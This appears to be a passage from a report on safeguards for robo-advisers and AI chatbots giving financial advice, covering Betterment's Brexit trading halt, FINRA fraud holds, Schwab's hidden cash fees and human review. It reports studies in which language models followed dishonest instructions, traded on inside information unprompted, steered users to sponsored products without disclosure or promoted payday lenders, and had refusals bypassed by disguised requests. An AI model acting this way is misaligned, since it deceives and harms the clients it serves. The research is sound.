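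The models' answers seldom mentioned this influence. When GPT-5.2 got a question wrong after reading the planted details, its answer did not mention their effect 76% of the time. Questions about accounts are quite different from personal advice, but the result suggests a risk for a chatbot with a memory. If its notes record a client's enthusiasm for technology shares, they might slant its answer to a question she asks months later, and she would have no way of knowing.

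### Betterment stops trading

Staff at a robo-adviser can also intervene. Staff at Betterment, a US firm that then managed $4.8 billion, stopped all clients from trading on the morning of 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union. Trading began at noon, two and a half hours after the US market opened. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016), the firm never trades in the first half-hour, so the decision added two hours.

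Betterment said it halted trading because prices could be erratic until the market settled down. Its spokesman said that human advisers delay trades all the time, and that people were mistaking Betterment for a day-trading platform. The client agreement allowed the firm to suspend access in volatile markets, with or without notice. InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) reports that the firm told only the human advisers who used its platform about the halt, not its retail clients. Finance Magnates' *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors* says the halt looked prudent but notes that some customers were unexpectedly unable to trade.

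Three competitors, Wealthfront, SigFig and FutureAdvisor, carried on as normal. SigFig's chief executive argued that a firm should halt trading only when orders aren't going through properly, which in his view had not happened that morning. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports that some other investment professionals called the halt overly paternalistic and others found it sensible.

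It is unclear whether the halt saved clients money. A reader commenting on RIABiz's *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'* claimed that prices swung unusually only in the first half-hour, and that anyone who sold after noon got less on average than they would have earlier. The comment is weak evidence because it included no calculation, but the same delay can easily give some clients a better price and others a worse one.

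The halt was a poor substitute for an adviser's phone call because it treated everyone alike. It would have given Ruth a morning to calm down, though she could still have sold afterward, and it would have made Tom wait for money he needed. Matthew Fronczke, a consultant interviewed by InvestmentNews, said that traditional advisers would have discussed each request with the client, and that selling could have been in a client's best interest.

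Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, told CNBC that the only thing he would do differently was put a notice in the app (Shidler, 2016, *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*). In 2017, the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients in advance when they might override the algorithm. A notice would have dealt with the complaint about secrecy, but Tom still could not have sold.

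### Holds for suspected exploitation

US brokerage firms have a more selective way to stop a client, but only in cases of suspected financial exploitation. Since February 2018, FINRA's rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* has let them pause a payment out of the account if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the client, and since March 2022 it has also let them pause a trade. The rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment.

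Suppose a 78-year-old client asks her broker to send $60,000 to a man she met online. If the firm has good reason to think he is deceiving her, it can hold the payment but must then start an internal review immediately. Within two business days, it must explain the hold to everyone authorised to use the account and to her trusted contact, a person she has named for the firm to call if it is worried about her. It does not have to tell anyone it suspects of taking part in the deception.

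The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. Together, these periods can last 55 business days, or 11 weeks. Regulators and courts can end a hold early or extend it.

A firm that wants to use this rule needs supervisory, compliance or legal staff who can impose a hold, and its procedures must identify them. Software could flag the $60,000 payment, but one of these people would still have to decide whether the suspicion was reasonable.

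The rule wouldn't help Ruth even if she were 70, because nobody is deceiving her. It protects firms from breaching certain other FINRA rules when they place a hold, but doesn't require them to place one. It also applies only to brokerage firms, so most robo-advisers fall outside it.

FINRA now wants to extend these powers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), published in January, proposed a shorter delay, or "speed bump", for clients of any age whom the firm reasonably believes to be targets of fraud. The firm would use the time to talk to the client away from the fraudster and show her how the scam works. FINRA first suggested a limit of five business days, but the version that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC in August allows ten. That version would also extend the maximum hold for older and vulnerable clients from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, when the authorities need more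 time.

The case for longer holds comes partly from a 2020 survey of brokerage firms, in which about 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. In its January notice, FINRA acknowledged that a hold could make clients miss investment opportunities or time-sensitive payments, and that some would see it as an intrusion and move their money elsewhere, but it could not estimate these costs. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supported short delays but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

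FINRA expects the speed bump to work best where the firm knows the customer and how to talk to her, and thinks full-service firms may find it more useful than others. A robo-adviser could impose the same delay, but it might have nobody to call the customer.

### What software could do instead

The cheapest substitute for an adviser's check is a warning on the screen. Its main weakness is that most warnings will be false, because harmful orders are rare. Suppose clients place 10,000 orders, of which 100 are harmful, and the software warns about 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. It will issue 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only one warning in 12 will be correct. Clients will soon learn to click past them. Powdthavee raises the same concern about chatbots that warn too often. His experiment measured whether chatbots gave warnings, but not whether investors obeyed them.

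A waiting period is harder to ignore, and it suits cases of panic and fraud because both depend on haste. FINRA supports its speed bump with research suggesting that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud, and that people who know about a particular scam are less likely to lose money to it. Both findings make it plausible that a pause would help, but neither measures how many people change their minds during one.

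When the client is right, waiting exposes her to further price changes. If prices typically move by d per cent a day, then over n days they typically move by about

d × √n

per cent. In a crash, d might be 3. On Tom's £35,000, a five-day wait would then mean a typical change of 6.7%, or about £2,300, and a ten-day wait 9.5%, or about £3,300. The change could be in his favour, but a fall of twice that size over ten days would leave him with about £28,400, too little for his tax bill.

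The software could reduce this drawback by asking why the client is selling. Someone who chooses "I need the money" could sell at once, while someone who chooses "I'm worried about the market" would wait until the next day. This copies the adviser's first question at little expense. Once Ruth learns which answer lets her sell immediately, she could choose it to avoid the wait, though having to give a false reason might make her think.

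Position limits cap the share of an account that a client can put into a single asset. If Maria puts $24,000 of her $40,000 into one cryptocurrency and it falls by 80%, she loses $19,200. With a limit of 10% per asset, she could invest only $4,000 and would lose $3,200, provided she doesn't open an account elsewhere to get around the limit. But a limit based on one account can block a harmless decision. A client with another $400,000 elsewhere could put a whole $40,000 account into one company and still have only about 9% of her money in it. Limits on risky assets also don't prevent panic selling, because the client is moving into cash, the safest option available.

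A second model could review the first one's advice or argue against the client's order. Zhao and colleagues tested a related safeguard, in which a model removed slanted information about the user before the main model read it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 49% to 67% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 55% to 71%, still below the 87% and 89% they scored when nobody had planted anything. Training a model on examples with planted preferences did not make it resistant to them.

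Such a filter could harm personal advice, because Maria's love of risk and the date of her house purchase are both personal information, and a filter that removed the first might also remove the second. A critic that reads the whole file avoids this problem but has the same information as the first model, so if Maria typed "20 years" by mistake, both models may accept it. A critic that objects to sound decisions also causes delays and leads people to ignore warnings, as other false alarms do.

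Software can also alert a trusted contact, someone the client has named for the firm to call if it is concerned. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those without one, 81% did not recall being asked and 49% were willing to name someone, so a robo-adviser could probably raise the number by asking at sign-up. These figures don't measure how many losses the contacts prevent. A trusted contact can't cancel an order, and may be the person exploiting the client. If the client's decision was sound, the firm has told someone else about her finances for no good reason.

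Stricter controls may also discourage people from using the service. In an experiment in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), few investors adopted a trading algorithm, but they were more likely to do so if they could override it. Some robo-advisers only make recommendations, so the client already makes the final decision. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022) studies one of these in employee savings plans.

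A firm could give clients more freedom over decisions they can undo. If Ruth sells and regrets it the next day, she can buy back in, perhaps at a somewhat higher price. The 78-year-old who sends $60,000 to a fraudster will probably never recover the money. The firm could therefore let clients override a delay on a sale when the proceeds stay in the account, and impose delays they can't override only on large payments to someone they have never paid.

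## Conflicts of interest and refusing improper instructions

Clients may also need protection from the firm that advises them, and critics of automation worry about losing advisers who would refuse improper instructions. Suppose a manager wants to move cautious clients into a fund that is no better than the one they hold but earns the firm more. At a firm with 100 advisers, he has to persuade all of them. If 30 think the move is wrong and refuse to make it, their clients stay in the existing fund. At a robo-adviser, he needs only one change to the list of approved funds, and the software applies it to every account.

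But human advisers also have conflicts of interest. In the mystery-shopping study by Mullainathan and colleagues, advisers talked clients out of low-cost index funds without a manager directing them to. Conflicts created by commissions arise in thousands of private conversations, where a regulator can hardly find them. A robo-adviser's conflict is in its code and settings, which an examiner can read, and correcting them fixes the problem for every account.

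Clients can't read an automated adviser's code, and a setting seldom shows why someone chose it. A rule that keeps at least 10% of each account in cash could come from a cautious investment committee or from a bank that wants deposits.

### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, launched a robo-adviser called Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. Every portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

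Schwab told clients in its official disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own analyses had shown that, under most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was really decided by "how much money the company wanted to make".

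A service like this can be expensive without ever sending a bill. Suppose a client has $100,000 with a robo-adviser that charges no fee. It keeps 10% of her account in cash, on which its bank pays 1.5 percentage points less than the market rate. Each year she loses

account × share in cash × interest gap = $100,000 × 10% × 1.5% = $150

A competitor that charges 0.25% and holds no cash would cost her $250, so the "free" service is cheaper only while cash makes up less than about 17% of the account (0.25 ÷ 1.5). At 30% cash, it costs her $450. These figures leave out the higher return she might have earned from shares or bonds.

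Three Schwab subsidiaries settled the case in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in surrendered profits and interest. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the robo-adviser's disclosures, advertising and marketing.

The SEC charged Schwab over what it had told clients between March 2015 and November 2018, but did not order the firm to stop earning money from their cash. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action claiming that Schwab had breached its fiduciary duty by putting too much of clients' money in cash, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). In disclosures from the same year, Schwab told clients about the conflict, saying that it earned income from the cash and that the cash lowered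 performance "under certain market conditions". This is milder than the SEC's phrase, "most market conditions".

### Whether an adviser would have noticed

An adviser reviewing one client's account would have seen some cash, which a prudent adviser might recommend anyway. The problem showed up in Schwab's analyses of the portfolios, and the people who chose the cash levels set them for all clients at once. Even an adviser who had found the problem would have had to tell clients that his employer's free service wasn't really free.

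In February 2015, before the launch, the trade publication RIABiz reported from Schwab's regulatory filing that the portfolios would hold between 7% and 30% in cash, a lot compared with Schwab's other managed accounts. Schwab also acknowledged in the filing that the bank's income gave the service a conflict of interest in deciding how much cash to hold. The reporters needed no information about any client to find this. An independent adviser could have done the same and steered clients elsewhere.

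The case therefore offers little evidence that an intuitive check on each recommendation protects clients from the firm. The employees best placed to object were those who had seen the analyses, and they would have had to object to the setting itself rather than to individual recommendations.

### Who refuses a dishonest instruction

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested people and language models on the same dishonest instructions. The task was to report die rolls, and higher numbers paid more, so anyone could cheat by reporting a six every time. The researchers had 390 participants write instructions for someone else to report the rolls, then gave these instructions to another 975 people, to GPT-4 and later to three other models.

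When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the people refused and reported honestly, although complying would have earned them money. The models overwhelmingly complied. Prohibiting cheating reduced it, and a strongly worded ban specific to the task reduced it most, but usually didn't eliminate it. A firm that relied on such bans would have to anticipate each kind of misconduct.

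The human result is only partly encouraging, because the other half complied with the instruction. The sums were also only a few cents. In a real firm, an adviser may lose his bonus or job for refusing an instruction, or his licence for obeying it, so the proportion who refuse could be higher or lower. The models in the study are now old.

Köbis and colleagues also found that how people give instructions affects their honesty. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for a machine, such as which number to report for a roll of two. Only about 15% were honest when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and leave the method to the machine.

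This finding makes the move from robo-advisers to language models look riskier. Someone at Schwab had to choose how much cash the portfolios would hold, but a manager who tells a language model to "increase revenue per client" does not have to write down which clients will lose money, and may not think about it. However, when participants wrote to the machine in ordinary language, only about a quarter of their instructions were dishonest, and the instructions were no more dishonest overall than those written for people.

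In earlier simulations cited by Köbis and colleagues, language-model agents seeking profit sometimes traded on inside information without being told to. Most safety tests in finance concern a different danger, a user who asks for help with misconduct. *FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models nearly always refused such requests in plain wording but often complied with disguised ones, though it tested fairly small open models and used requests that one of them had already refused. At Schwab, by contrast, the firm made the questionable decision and its clients knew nothing about it.

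### Models told to favour a sponsor

Chatbots may soon face this kind of conflict regularly. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when the company running them has a financial interest in the answer. They told 23 models to act as booking assistants for a travel site and asked them, without insisting, to favour flights from airlines that paid the site. The user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price.

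Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Promoting them is rarely necessary for that purpose, so a model could have followed the prompt fully without mentioning them.

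| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

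The ranges in the third column cover richer and poorer users, with and without extra reasoning, and count only the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the flights and the loans but worst on disclosure, so a firm can't assume that a model that does well on one measure will do well on the others. All five developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

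Wu and colleagues also gave some models exact figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission. They described the choice with a formula:

probability of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (c − s) ÷ w + γ × r × s)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The cheaper flight costs c and the sponsored one costs s, the user's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. A model's general leaning towards the sponsor is α, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's interests and the company's, respectively. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, (c − s) ÷ w is −0.5 for a user with $1,400 and only −0.0035 for a user with $200,000. A model with a high β is therefore much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer user than to the richer one.

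Most models responded to the user's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few percentage points. A larger commission presumably tempts a human adviser more, so a cap on commissions might restrain the adviser, but it would do little about a model that favours the sponsor because the prompt suggests it.

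In tests by Wu and colleagues, rewording the request to favour sponsors made no significant difference. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A firm that writes "act in the client's best interest" into its prompt therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

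Users can reduce sponsored recommendations themselves by adding a short request to their message. Maier and colleagues tried this in the flight test, on ten open models and two from OpenAI. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53% to zero on OpenAI's. This works because the user has told the model how to choose. An investor usually can't do that, because the cheapest fund may not suit her, and Schwab's clients would have had to know that the cash was the problem. She could more easily ask the model to act as her independent adviser, but a similar request was the least effective of the four tested and left the rate at 20.1% on the open models.

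The exact rates in these studies depend on how the researchers counted. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 answers, and the proportion classified as favouring the sponsor was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. They also reported that both OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 attempts, but they counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if it warned against such loans. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to establish that, because even 30 correct answers would be consistent with an error rate of almost 10%.

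None of these experiments involved choosing investments, where a conflict of interest is harder to see than a doubled air fare. The payday-lender test comes closest, and its gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models is too large for a counting problem to explain. The test shows that developers can build a model that declines to promote a harmful financial product even when the company running it asks it to.

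### Disclosing or removing the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict is to disclose it. Schwab disclosed its conflict in a filing before the launch, but its advertisements promised no hidden fees, and a client who saw both would probably have remembered the advertisements. Telling her what the conflict cost in dollars, such as the $150 in the example above, would have been more useful. If the firm uses a chatbot, it should also display the disclosure separately, in fixed wording, because a model that writes its own answers may leave it out.

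A ban also removes the temptation, but the firm then has to make money some other way. If it had to pay clients the market rate on their cash, it would probably charge a fee. The client might not pay less than before, but she could compare the fee with other firms' fees, and the firm would no longer gain by holding more cash than she needs.

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed going beyond disclosure. According to the law firm Stinson, the rule would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts in the technology they use with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) says the rule aimed to prevent firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors.

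Firms objected to the proposed rule's breadth. Shustak Reynolds & Partners' *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* lists some of what it covered, including certain types of "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". A correlation matrix is a table showing how investments move together. Investment firms have used these tables for decades, so the rule could have reached well beyond AI. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, complained of "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

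On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said any future rule would start from a new proposal. ACA Group's *SEC Withdraws 14 Rule Proposals from Its Agenda* notes that the agency did not explain the decision. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, SEC chair Paul Atkins had told Congress nine days earlier that the agency would consider how its rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build up.

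Both sides could cite the Schwab case. The SEC obtained $187 million under existing law, which suggests that a new rule would have overlapped with its existing powers. But the settlement came more than seven years after the launch, and it punished misleading statements, so a firm that describes the same arrangement accurately may be able to continue it. The withdrawn rule would probably have required such a firm to address the underlying conflict, and a narrower version could have kept that requirement without covering every table of correlations.

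### Checking what the software is built to do

A firm or an examiner can also look for conflicts in the calculation. Suppose a robo-adviser chooses the portfolio with the highest value of

expected return − (λ ÷ 2) × variance + κ × firm's income

where the first two terms are the textbook formula and κ is the weight on the firm's own earnings. A loyal service has a κ of zero. But a reviewer who checks only κ would miss a conflict like Schwab's, because a firm can leave its income out of the formula and still require every portfolio to hold at least 10% in cash.

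The reviewer should therefore remove each such limit in turn and run the software again. If cash falls from 10% to 2% of a typical $100,000 account, the limit accounts for $8,000 of the cash, which costs the client $120 a year at the 1.5-point gap. The firm then has to give a client-related reason for the limit. It may have one, such as avoiding forced sales when people withdraw money.

A language model has no such formula to read, so the reviewer has to audit it as they would for facts about the client, by comparing repeated answers with and without the firm's interest in the prompt. This comparison can miss a bias from training, which would be present in both sets of answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to sell to simulated customers also became better at getting real people to buy, and that little stops companies from training models for sales. To detect such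 a bias, a reviewer would need to know what the developer rewarded during training, or at least compare the model's recommendations with those of another company's model.

### Giving staff a way to object

With software, fewer people have to go along with a harmful decision, so those who remain need a way to stop it. A firm could require several people, including at least one outside sales, to approve any setting that affects its own income. If each person would refuse an improper setting half the time, as people did in the die-roll experiment, and they decided independently, one improper setting in eight would get all three approvals from a group of three (0.5³). Colleagues who share a manager and a bonus scheme don't decide independently, so more than one in eight would be approved.

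The people who approve a setting also need to see what it costs clients. At Schwab, everyone who approved the portfolios would have had to see the analysis of the cash. Other employees should be able to raise objections later with someone who can suspend the setting and does not report to the manager who wanted it. If the firm has to record each objection and its reply, an examiner can find out years later who knew about the cost and why they accepted it.

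## Human review of automated recommendations

Someone has to look at what the software recommends to know whether it suits a particular client, because even careful approval of the settings doesn't show this. A firm can have a person approve every recommendation before it takes effect, or it can send people only the cases that meet a set condition, which is called escalation. It can also have staff monitor totals, such as how many clients the software puts into risky portfolios, and give them the power to halt the system.

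| Arrangement | What the person sees | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every case | Each client's answers and recommendation | An odd recommendation for one client | Anything a tired or trusting reviewer overlooks |
| Escalation | Cases that trip a rule | Contradictory answers, signs of confusion, unusual requests | Wrong answers that look normal |
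| Monitoring with a halt | Totals and trends | A faulty update that affects hundreds of clients | Errors that affect a few clients, or that were there from the start |

Monitoring is the cheapest check and the least sensitive. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 recommendations a month and normally puts 3,000 of the clients into high-risk portfolios. Chance alone makes that number vary by about √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 46. If staff halt the system when the number differs from 3,000 by at least three times that amount, they will notice an update that wrongly moves 500 clients into high-risk portfolios, but probably not one that moves 60. They would not notice that Maria mistyped a date. They would also have missed the cash in Schwab's portfolios, because it was there from the first day and the total never jumped.

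Two surveys, neither about investment advice, found that some firms can't halt their AI systems quickly. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" for models that cross preset limits. Only 19% monitored in real time for drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. SAS and Microsoft, which helped produce the survey, sell AI software to banks. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 leaders in business and government, in which 65% could halt an AI agent immediately and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live.

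A halt can also be automatic. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group thought "predefined circuit breakers" might be appropriate for some higher-risk uses. A circuit breaker works even if nobody is watching, but someone still has to choose the limit that triggers it.

### The Canadian model

Canada requires a registered person to take responsibility for each client's portfolio. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body of the provincial and territorial regulators, described how this works online in Staff Notice 31-342, *Guidance for Portfolio Managers Regarding Online Advice* (CSA, 2015). Online firms get no exemption from the ordinary rules. The CSA described the services it had approved as hybrids and distinguished them from US robo-advisers. *CSA provides guidance for portfolio managers*,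 from Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, adds that the notice should help to dispel the idea that Canada permits "advice without a representative".

The client fills in an online questionnaire, and an advising representative, an individual registered with the regulator, decides whether it has collected enough information. In most cases software then proposes an investor profile and a model portfolio. The representative checks that the profile reflects what the client said and is responsible for making sure that the portfolio suits her. After that, the firm keeps her account in line with the approved portfolio, which includes rebalancing the account.

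At most of the firms the CSA described, a representative always communicates with a new client before the firm finishes gathering information. At the others, a representative contacts the client only if the answers raise a question, so the questionnaire has to detect inconsistencies and other triggers. The CSA is warier of these firms, asking them to demonstrate that they can identify the clients who need a call, and it may restrict them to simple investments.

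Maria's mistyped "20 years" shows why the CSA might be wary. A representative who rings every new client will probably ask what the money is for and hear about the house. One who rings only in response to a trigger won't ring her if she also chose "general investing", because her answers don't conflict. He will still compare her profile with the form, but they will match because both contain the same mistake. Even a firm that contacts every client may learn little, because the notice allows email and internet chat as well as telephone and video.

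Under the notice, the system should also prompt clients to update their information at least once a year, and a representative must review every change and consider whether the portfolio is still suitable. A representative will therefore see that Maria has lost her job if she reports it, but if she ignores the prompt, will know no more than Wealthfront's software would.

Two other features make the representative's task manageable. The firm must employ enough representatives as it gains clients, although the CSA sets no ratio. The portfolios the CSA had approved contained only simple investments, mainly exchange-traded funds, low-cost mutual funds and cash, without borrowing or short selling (bets that a price will fall). The CSA thought it fairly easy to judge whether such a portfolio suits a client. A firm wanting to offer complex products through the same process would face closer scrutiny.

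The CSA notice is old, but the Alberta Securities Commission's website still listed it in 2026, with no proposed amendments, alongside the registration rules as amended on 1 January 2026 and a separate December 2024 notice on AI. The guidance sets out what representatives are responsible for, but contains no figures on how often they reject what the software proposes or how often they are right to do so.

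### The cost of reviewing everyone

The benefits and drawbacks of reviewing every recommendation depend on a few numbers that firms rarely publish, so this example uses invented figures. A firm makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 (2%) are unsuitable. A reviewer catches 70% of the unsuitable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The reviewer catches 140 of the 200 unsuitable recommendations and misses the other 60. He also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 suitable ones (5%), so fewer than a quarter of the recommendations he flags are unsuitable. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 reviews take about 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

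If the reviewer's time costs £90 an hour, each review costs £15 and all of them together cost £150,000. Suppose an unsuitable recommendation costs a client £2,000 on average. Catching 140 of them then saves clients £280,000, which is £130,000 more than the reviews cost. But false alarms also cost money, because the firm delays a sound investment or talks a client out of it. If each of the 490 false alarms costs more than about £265 (£130,000 ÷ 490), the reviewer costs the clients and the firm together more than he saves them.

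The result depends even more on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If he caught 37.5% of them, he would save clients £150,000, which only just covers the cost of his time. At 30%, he would cost £30,000 more than he saved, even if his false alarms cost nothing, and the firm could still tell clients that a person checks every recommendation.

### Which cases to escalate

Instead of treating everyone alike, the firm can review a case only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is unsuitable, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer detects it and c the cost of the review. The review prevents the loss only if the recommendation is unsuitable and the reviewer notices, so its expected saving is p × L × d. The firm should therefore review when

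p × L × d > c

or, rearranged, when p is greater than c ÷ (L × d). With the invented figures, that is £15 ÷ (£2,000 × 0.7), or about 1.1%.

In the example, 2% of recommendations are unsuitable on average, so reviewing everyone is better than reviewing no one. But the firm may do better by separating risky cases from routine ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 clients gave contradictory answers or have large debts, and 120 of their recommendations are unsuitable. That is 12%, far above the threshold. Among the other 9,000 clients, 80 recommendations are unsuitable, or about 0.9%, which is below the threshold.

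| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 1,000 risky cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of review | 1,667 | 167 |
| Unsuitable recommendations caught | 140 | 84 |
| Unsuitable recommendations missed | 60 | 116 |
| False alarms | 490 | 44 |
| Losses prevented | £280,000 | £168,000 |
| Cost of review | £150,000 | £15,000 |
| Net benefit | £130,000 | £153,000 |

Escalation saves the firm £135,000 in staff time, but 56 more clients receive unsuitable recommendations and lose £112,000 in total, leaving a net gain of £23,000. The rule treats a pound saved by the firm as equal to a pound lost by a client, and a client may reasonably disagree. A firm that never has to compensate clients would be tempted to treat their losses as close to zero and review no recommendations.

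If each false alarm costs £100 and the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound recommendations, the rule becomes p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × 0.05 × £100, which raises the threshold to about 1.4%.

The size of the loss matters more. The basic threshold falls to about 0.2% for a client with £10,000 at stake and rises to almost 11% for one with £200. If the firm applied the rule literally, it would send reviewers to wealthy clients, although £200 may matter more to someone with no other savings. The firm could correct for this by giving more weight to losses that would leave a client unable to pay for something she needs.

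Firms can also refer cases to a human adviser for reasons that are hard to measure in money. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes an example the FCA approved of, in which a firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need help from a human adviser. This addresses the Massachusetts Securities Division's concern about confused clients who fill in the form plausibly, but only if their confusion shows in what they type.

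### When the software is confidently wrong

The escalation rule needs a value for p, the chance that a recommendation is unsuitable, and the firm usually has to estimate it from the same information that produced the recommendation. From Maria's "20 years" and "general investing", the software might estimate p at 0.1%. The expected saving from a review would then be £1.40, and no one would review her case. Her recommendation is certainly wrong, but the software can't detect the error because it lacks the same fact it needed to choose a suitable portfolio.

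Escalation therefore works when the software detects some sign of trouble. Critics who defend the gut check are mostly concerned with cases where the form looks fine but the adviser knows better. Lowering the escalation threshold helps very little with these, because Maria's case would still be among the last that anyone reviewed.

The firm can look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of the recommendations that no rule flagged. In the invented example, a sample of 300 from the 9,000 routine cases would contain two or three unsuitable recommendations, and the reviewer would catch about two. That is too few to justify the £4,500 cost under the firm's escalation rule. The sample is mainly useful for checking the estimate of p. If a faulty update made 5% of the routine recommendations unsuitable, the reviewer would find about ten in a sample of 300, and the firm would know that the routine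 group was no longer safe.

The reviewer would have to speak to the clients in the sample. If he only reads their forms, he will accept Maria's 20 years as the software did, and the firm will take his approval as evidence that its estimate was right.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

These calculations assume that the reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes whatever the software recommends. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

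In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

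In the investment example, full review paid for itself only if the reviewer caught more than 37.5% of the mistakes. Of the three groups of radiologists, only the most experienced did better than that. Grading scans differs from judging portfolios, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But the radiologists were working in their own field, and mistakes came up in almost a third of the 40 scans. A reviewer has more reason to stop looking for mistakes when they come up in only one of every 50 recommendations.

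Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. Green thinks requiring oversight can make things worse, because it gives the public false confidence in a flawed system and lets the institution that chose the system shift the blame to the employee who approved its output. He wants an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

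Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people can't escape by switching to a competitor. An investor can leave, but she is unlikely to if the firm tells her that an adviser approves every plan and she can't tell how carefully. The objection also applies to Canada. In its notice, the CSA asks to see a firm's questionnaire, profiles and processes before launch, but not evidence of how many mistakes the representatives catch.

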